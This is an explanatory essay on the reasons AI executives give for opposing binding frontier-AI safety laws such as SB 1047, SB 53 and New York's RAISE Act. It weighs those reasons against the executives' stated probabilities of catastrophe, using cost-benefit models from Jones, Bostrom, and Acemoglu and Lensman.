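# Justifications AI executives give for opposing binding safety rules

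## Which safety rules have AI executives opposed, and how likely do they think catastrophe is?

Since 2023, the heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and a few have put the chance at ten percent or more. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since passed rules aimed at severe harms from AI. AI companies fought some of these rules, asked for changes to others and endorsed a few.

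Executives and investors have given six main reasons for their opposition: that early rules would lock bad practices into law, that rules should wait for evidence of danger, that China would gain, that only national governments should act, that rules would shield the largest companies from competition, and that open research would suffer. These reasons may or may not be consistent with expecting a ten percent chance of disaster, depending partly on which rule the person opposed and what they meant by disaster.

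### How strict the rules are

A binding rule is a legal requirement that a regulator or court can enforce. Most of the larger frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) had published their own safety policies before any law required them to, so much of the dispute has been about enforcement.

The lightest kind of binding rule is a transparency rule, which makes a developer publish its safety plan and report dangerous incidents but does not set what the plan must achieve. A testing rule is stricter and requires the developer to find out whether a model could cause severe harm before releasing it. Liability makes the developer pay if it was careless, and is stricter if a court can act before any harm has happened. Under pre-release approval, the developer cannot release a model until a government or an authorised body has cleared it. A pause, the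 strictest rule, stops all development beyond some point. This order is rough because most statutes mix these elements, and a harsh liability law can burden a company more than a lenient approval scheme.

The bill that set off most of the argument, California's SB 1047, combined testing with liability. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, a line that no publicly known model had crossed at the time. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That meant one of these:

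- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that commits what would be crimes with little human oversight
- other harms of comparable gravity

The bill prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

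SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model, and it left them to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could order a developer to stop a violation even without such harm or threat. Earlier drafts were stricter. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, writes that the original bill would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. McKay, in *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, reports that amendments in August 2024 removed a planned new state agency, limited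 the fines to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, and dropped a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. Anthropic first asked for substantial changes. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting it.

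SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

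Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic (2025) listed a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents and fines for developers that break the commitments in their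 own frameworks. These fines make the law somewhat more than a disclosure rule, because the state can enforce the commitments a company chooses to make.

Opponents won concessions on SB 53 too. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators addressed their concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic was still the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI welcomed it as a route to harmonisation with federal rules. Lima-Strong reports that trade groups whose members include some of the large AI companies had urged Newsom to veto it. A company's own statements may therefore understate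 the opposition it supports through its trade groups.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It sets a stricter deadline than California's for reporting a critical incident, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It also drops the prohibition on release and lowers the maximum fine to $1 million for a first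 violation and $3 million for later ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported the act after Hochul signed it. A month earlier, a network of political fundraising groups backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had singled out Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, as a target in the coming elections. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

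Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them for "systemic risks", reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

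None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and none imposes a pause. Executives have sometimes asked for stricter rules than legislators passed. In May 2023, for example, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. But the state bills that companies worked hardest to stop or soften were on the lower and middle steps of the scale.

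### What the executives have said about the odds

People in the field call a personal estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The term has no agreed definition, so estimates differ in which outcomes they count, what period they cover, and whether they assume that someone builds an AI far more capable than people.

| Person | Estimate | What the statement was about |
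|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (September 2025) | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 10–20% (March 2024) | AI ending humanity |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No figure; above zero and big enough to take seriously (October 2025) | Doom, undefined |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No figure; above zero and worth careful research (February 2024) | Doom, undefined |
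| Sundar Pichai, Google | No figure; underlying risk "actually pretty high" (2025) | Doom, undefined |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Below 0.01% (2024) | AI wiping out humanity |
| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | 0% (2024) | Doom, undefined |

Amodei's figure is the one critics quote most, and it is easy to misread. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that he was asked on stage for his p(doom), which it defines as the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of their going "really, really well". Those numbers leave no room for a middling future, so they look more like a rough division of possible outcomes than a forecast of extinction. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10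 to 25 percent. He included misuse by people or states, and conflict between them, as well as failures of the AI itself. A lasting dictatorship built on AI would presumably count, even if everyone survived it.

Musk's estimate is lower than Amodei's but refers to a worse outcome, so someone who accepted it could reasonably be more alarmed. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said the result would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

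Estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote that there was about a 50 percent chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most or all people would die at about 20 percent. If Amodei's 25 percent divided in the same proportion, it would include a 10 percent chance that most or all people would die, but nothing he has said establishes that it does.

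An estimate of ten percent is not unusual among specialists. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4 percent, and a median of 5 percent, for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power within a hundred years. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. All of these figures are personal judgements, and nobody has a tested method for producing them.

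### Who has to answer the charge of inconsistency

Among the heads of frontier developers in the table, only Amodei and Musk have given an estimate of ten percent or more. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, could arguably be included, since he suggested in 2011 that the figure might be 5 percent or might be 50. Because these people have named a probability, one can ask whether their reasons for opposing a rule are consistent with it.

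Altman, Hassabis and Pichai call the risk serious but give no number, so their opposition to a rule cannot contradict their own estimate. Altman and Hassabis did, however, sign the 2023 statement, which ranks the danger with nuclear war, and someone who holds that view should explain why a particular law against the danger is a bad idea. It is hard to say how strong that explanation must be without knowing whether "serious" means 1 percent or 20 percent.

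Others reject the premise that AI is likely to cause catastrophe, so their opposition to safety rules is consistent with their beliefs. Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is not a living thing with motives. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has rated extinction by AI as less likely than extinction by asteroid. When Anthropic reported a largely automated cyberattack in November 2025, he accused those raising the alarm of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI.

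It is less clear how likely Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks catastrophe is. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made freely available. His 2025 position is closer to Altman's than to Andreessen's, though Meta has been among the firmest opponents of binding rules.

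The two chief executives with the highest stated estimates both came to favor SB 1047, though Amodei had reservations and only Musk endorsed it. The companies that opposed the bill to the end had leaders who gave no figure, or prominent figures who thought the danger imaginary. This complicates the usual accusation of hypocrisy, because it shows that a high estimate can go together with support for binding rules. Musk's company, however, still declined most of the European code.

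Amodei supports some regulation. He told CBS in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI, and Anthropic backed SB 53 when its main competitors would not. But he also sees a one-in-four chance of things going very badly, which raises the question of why he objected to the stricter first version of SB 1047 and why he regarded a transparency law as a strong enough place to start.

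## How can someone who expects a ten percent risk oppose rules against it?

Someone who expects a ten percent chance of catastrophe can still oppose a rule meant to prevent it. The rule might not work, it might create new dangers, or it might cost more than the added safety is worth. An inequality from cost-benefit analysis keeps these objections apart. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the rule, and r the share of that chance that the rule removes. Let e be any risk that the rule adds, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C all the rule's other costs, from paperwork to useful products that arrive late. The rule is worth having if

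(r × p − e) × L > C

The expression in brackets is the net fall in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a rule removes a tenth of a 10 percent risk but drives some work to less careful companies, which adds half a percentage point. The risk falls to 9.5 percent, and the rule is worth having if half a percent of L is more than C.

Andreessen and LeCun can object that p is small, because they think the danger is close to imaginary. Someone who accepts p = 0.10, or who shares Musk's or Amodei's estimate, cannot make that objection and has to argue that r is low, that e is high or that C is high.

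### Which term each reason relies on

| Reason | Term | What the person has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules would lock in bad practices | Low r, perhaps high e | The required practices do little for safety, or crowd out better ones |
| Rules should wait for evidence | Low r for now | A later rule would remove much more of the risk and would come in time |
| China would gain | High e | Slowing American companies hands the lead to a more dangerous developer |
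| Only national governments should act | Low r, high C | State laws add little safety, and complying with many of them is expensive |
| Rules would shield the largest companies | High C | Rules drive out competitors that would have served the public better |
| Open research would suffer | High C, perhaps high e | Rules stop useful work, including outside research on safety |
| Delay forgoes cures and growth | High C | AI will bring large benefits soon, and the rule will hold them up |

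Because r is a share of the total risk from all sources, even a well-designed California law has a low r if most of the danger comes from developers it does not cover.

An objection that a rule adds risk (e) needs much smaller numbers than an objection to its cost (C), because the added risk is multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe (L). If the risk without the rule (p) is 10 percent and the rule removes 5 percent of that risk (r), it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. If it also adds more than half a percentage point, it does net harm even if it costs nothing. An objection based on cost alone needs a cost comparable to a fraction of L, which is enormous for human extinction.

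A reason for opposing a rule is consistent with a ten percent estimate if the rule fails the inequality at p = 0.10 when the reason is true, though the reason may in fact be false. If the rule fails only when the person also believes something else, the reason is consistent only with that further premise, which the person has to state and defend. If the rule passes at p = 0.10 even when the reason is true, the reason is inconsistent with the estimate, and the objection makes sense only for someone who thinks the risk is much smaller.

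Objecting to one rule is different from objecting to every binding rule. Someone who says "This law requires the wrong tests" is claiming that one law would remove little of the risk, which suggests that a law with the right tests would be worth having. If they expect a ten percent risk, they should be able to describe a rule they would accept. Rejecting every binding rule requires the much stronger claim that no available rule removes enough risk to justify its costs and side effects.

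Some academic arguments against regulation also apply only to certain kinds of rules. In a theoretical model by the economist Joshua Gans, holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. That result counts against requiring approval before release, but it supports liability, which is also a binding rule.

### What half a percentage point is worth

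Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and the rule is weak, with r = 5 percent and e = 0. If p = 0.10, the rule lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. That prevents 1.7 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans.

US agencies price such reductions with the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If a thousand people would each pay $14,200 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure, which the department updates for prices and incomes. At this price, preventing 1.7 million expected deaths is worth about $24 trillion, roughly five-sixths of what the US economy produces in a year.

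Published estimates of compliance costs are tiny by comparison. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, and up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns that AI laws could cost the economy billions of dollars, though it calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

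Since the estimates are unreliable, it makes sense to try some high ones. SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. If eight companies each spent $1 billion a year on compliance for ten years, the total would be $80 billion, or one three-hundredth of the benefit. Or suppose developers spend $500 billion a year on AI and a rule adds 17 percent to that. Ten years of compliance would then cost $850 billion, still less than a twenty-fifth of the benefit.

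Fines hardly affect C, because they move money from a company to the state. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The cap is a better argument that r is low, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue could treat a $1 million fine as a business expense.

Some opponents of regulation argue that its costs kill people, because poorer people live shorter lives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question* says that a rule costing more than around $75 million per life saved can be expected to kill more people than it saves. It also says that analysts should count lost opportunities as well as compliance spending. On compliance spending alone, even the $850 billion rule would cost only $500,000 per expected life saved.

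The official price of $14.2 million per life is based on small everyday risks, but it can still apply to extinction here because the rule would lower each person's risk by only half a percentage point. At that price, the reduction is worth about $71,000 per person. Most people could not pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, whereas $71,000 spread over ten years is a large but affordable sum. If the true value were a tenth as high, the rule would still be worth $2.4 trillion.

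None of this gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only living people. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model that does the same. His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of the total risk. Even so, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year on reducing the risk.

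Jones also varied these assumptions across ten million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at ten percent has ruled out the first explanation, so the natural remaining reason to spend nothing is that spending would do little to reduce the risk.

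The result changes if the catastrophe is smaller. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, by the count Jones uses. The table keeps p at 0.10 and e at zero, and shows the share of the risk a rule would have to remove to justify its cost under each of the two high estimates.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Benefit if r is 5% | r needed if the rule costs $80 billion | r needed if the rule costs $850 billion |
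|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million (all Americans) | $24 trillion | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 million (as in Covid-19) | $92 billion | 4% | 46% |
| 100,000 | $7 billion | 56% | More than 100% |

Someone who expects a ten percent risk of extinction therefore cannot consistently oppose a rule just because compliance is expensive, unless they also think the rule would do almost nothing. That objection can be consistent if the ten percent refers to a disaster with 100,000 deaths. The smallest cyberattack that SB 1047 counted as a critical harm would cause $500 million in damage, so a rule that cut the risk of one by half a percentage point would be worth just $2.5 million. This is a practical reason for executives to define catastrophe when they estimate its risk.

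### The cures and growth that delay would cost

C is much larger if it includes the good AI would have done sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, delaying it would also kill people.

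The deaths caused by delaying AI can outnumber those prevented by a weak safety rule. A rule that cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9.5 percent would save 40 million expected lives in a world of eight billion people. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about eight months. So if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a rule that delayed it by a year would lead to more deaths than it prevented. That assumption is extreme, since treatments have to reach patients and people would still have accidents. Even so, the argument from lost benefits deserves more attention than complaints about paperwork.

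#### How much risk growth and longer lives can justify

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for what AI might bring. His first model has society choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a small chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

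annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

The average American values a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With an annual risk of 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so taking the risk makes sense. With an annual risk of 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so taking the risk no longer makes sense.

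As people grow richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. That point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. With an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the wellbeing people can get from income has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

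In Jones's second model, which is closer to how executives talk about p, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it survives, it gets faster growth and perhaps longer lives. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
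|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, no amount of wealth justifies a ten percent risk of extinction, so a rule that delayed AI at that level of risk would sacrifice no net benefit. Longer lives change this result because they offset the risk of death directly, whereas extra money soon adds little. Someone who expects a ten percent risk and complains that rules would slow economic growth must therefore also assume either that AI will greatly extend life or that extra wealth keeps its value much better than γ = 2 implies.

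Jones counts the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, but gives less weight to later years. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving later years more weight lowers the largest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI lengthens them. He also treats a ten percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and their view could lower the acceptable risk.

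These cutoffs compare adopting AI with never adopting it. With a binding rule, the choice is usually between AI now and somewhat safer AI later, and a person can think AI is worth a ten percent risk and still prefer a smaller one. In a version of Jones's second model that includes a delay, with γ at 2, growth of 10 percent and longer lives, a rule that removes 5 percent of a ten percent risk is worth having if it delays AI by less than about 13 months. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing for safety work. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that some pause was best for certain values of the model's inputs.

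#### Why a powerful technology can call for slow adoption

The economics paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a transformative technology. In its model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

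Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

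In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it. And when the long-run benefits are very large, getting them a little later makes little difference to their total value. But if the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth favors faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

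Acemoglu and Lensman's model measures the welfare of a typical household, which values output minus damage and gives less weight to the future. It does not include deaths or longer lives, so it cannot be used to rebut someone whose main concern is curing disease. It also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not it uses the technology, though they note that early adoption might make sense if it taught people how to use the technology safely. They model the spread of a technology through the economy, while most frontier AI rules govern development and release.

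Still, the model helps explain how a company can oppose a rule that would benefit society. A company bears only part of the damage from a disaster, so it adopts the technology too soon. It judges its own interests correctly when it leaves out most of L, but an executive who speaks about the public interest has to count all of it.

#### The case for hurrying

Bostrom gives the strongest version of the argument from lost benefits. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of living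 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the largest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Like Jones's cutoffs, these figures compare launching with never launching. Bostrom then calculates how long to wait while safety improves. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 5 percent, an immediate launch is best when safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and a delay of about seven months is best when it removes half. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best delay is eight months at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. For a ten percent risk, the same calculation gives an immediate launch at the slower rate and a delay of about 19 months at the faster one.

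In this model, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 22 percent of a ten percent risk. If the risk is 25 percent, the figure Amodei has given for things going very badly, removing 7 percent of it is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could "greatly reduce" the risk, so he can believe in the cures and still want to slow down. He also writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. His view of r in the inequality has changed since then.

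Bostrom's simple model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which implies an average of 40 more years of life. The world's actual death rate, 170,000 people a day, is only about 0.8 percent of the population per year, because many people are young. With that lower rate, the best delay for a ten percent risk and slow safety progress rises from zero to roughly four years.

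The conclusion depends even more on whose welfare counts. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and says he has left out other important factors. Extinction is a far greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom notes that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The abstract is more qualified. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favors moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly to study the actual system before fully deploying it.

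Bostrom's analysis therefore supports some of what binding rules try to do. He finds that the best policy is to launch if tests go well and wait if they go badly, and says that testing is valuable only if decision-makers will act on the results. A testing rule could require them to. But he also lists ways that a pause could backfire. It might come too early, exempt the military, move work to less careful developers or need oppressive enforcement. These are claims about r and e, and they would matter even to someone who did not expect AI to cure anything. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 445*, summarized the paper as saying that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

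Someone who expects a ten percent risk of extinction can consistently oppose a safety rule because of lost benefits only if they believe that AI will soon make lives much longer or that wealth keeps its value unusually well, and that the rule would cause too long a delay for the safety it adds. They also have to give little weight to future generations, or expect those generations to gain enough from AI to justify the risk. These premises could support opposition to a long pause or a slow system of pre-release approval. They give little reason to oppose a transparency rule like SB 53, since publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents should hardly delay a cure.

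## Would early rules fix the wrong safety practices in law?

Unlike a transparency rule, SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The state might judge badly, and the mistaken rule or practice could persist after research had shown it to be wrong, which is called lock-in. Anthropic (2024) gave the fullest version of this argument in a July letter to the chair of the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

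Anthropic wrote that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. But it objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for inadequate safety measures even when no harm has occurred. At the time, the bill required developers to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it let the state sue those that fell short. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider.

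Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to write that guidance. Best practices were still being worked out through original research, and the agency's staff would have no experience building frontier models. Officials might "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. The warning about "locking the industry in" to poor practices came in a passage about the requirement that developers describe their tests precisely enough for others to reproduce them.

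Anthropic also complained that the agency's mandate was vague and gave officials too much latitude. This partly undercuts the first objection, because officials who apply a vague standard can change their minds as the science improves. That makes lock-in less likely, although companies will find the law harder to predict.

### The deterrence model

Anthropic proposed a deterrence model, which leaves safety measures to the company and holds it liable if a catastrophe follows. It has three steps:

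1. Anyone developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish a safety plan. The company decides what goes in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state mainly enforces honesty. It can penalise a company that has no plan, does not carry out its plan or lies about it, and it can act against an imminent catastrophe.
3. After a catastrophe, a court examines the plan. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the company shares the liability, even if someone else used the model to do the harm.

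Anthropic justified the third step by arguing that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies revised their plans. Companies that did not believe in catastrophic risk could ignore it "at their own peril".

Legislators accepted part of this argument. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group that backed the bill, writes that they limited fines, removed the new agency, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Calvin adds that developers would have to record their specific tests before release instead of before training. But the amendments let an existing state agency write binding rules for outside auditors.

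Six days later, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom its qualified approval of the bill, which it described as about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It still worried that the audit rules and court orders could bring back enforcement before any harm occurred. It also acknowledged that the immaturity of safety research is a reason both to avoid prescribing methods too early and to make companies invest in the research. Anthropic wrote that if the law only required companies to publish their plans, they could publish very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

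In the same letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. Serious misuse could therefore become possible a year or two before such rules are in place, when little but honesty requirements and the threat of liability would restrain companies.

### Evidence from Anthropic's own policy

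Amodei returned to the argument in 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay in which he called for binding rules. He writes that if Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, 95 percent of its compliance effort may well go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times. He gives no breakdown of the effort, so the 95 percent is best read as an illustration.

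Anthropic has revised some of the early rules in its own safety policy. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original policy of September 2023 required comprehensive testing after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this made teams test often instead of testing well, and changed the interval to six months in October 2024. It also dropped a rule that testers use 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, because new research can make such details obsolete. If those requirements had been in a statute, Anthropic would have needed the legislature to change them.

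A useless requirement can also add risk if it diverts people from better safety work. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 12 percent without any safety work, and voluntary work has cut it to 10 percent. If a bad rule diverts a quarter of that work to paperwork, and the benefit falls in proportion, the risk rises to 10.5 percent. The rule would then have to reduce the risk by half a percentage point to offset that increase. But a company can hire more people, and one whose leader expects a 10 percent risk of extinction has good reason to, so the diversion is a serious problem only if qualified people are scarce.

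#### Hayek and the regulator's ignorance

Amodei attributes the general point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy. Amodei writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

Developers know more about their models than officials do. But Hayek thought markets could coordinate scattered knowledge because prices carry information about what people want and what things cost. Nobody pays developers to protect strangers from a catastrophe, so a developer can know how to reduce the risk and have little financial reason to do it. Anthropic had made the same point in its July letter. The appeal to Hayek supports letting companies choose their methods more than it supports letting them choose how much risk other people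 bear.

#### The Collingridge dilemma

Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society to control easily. Once the need for change is apparent, he wrote, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

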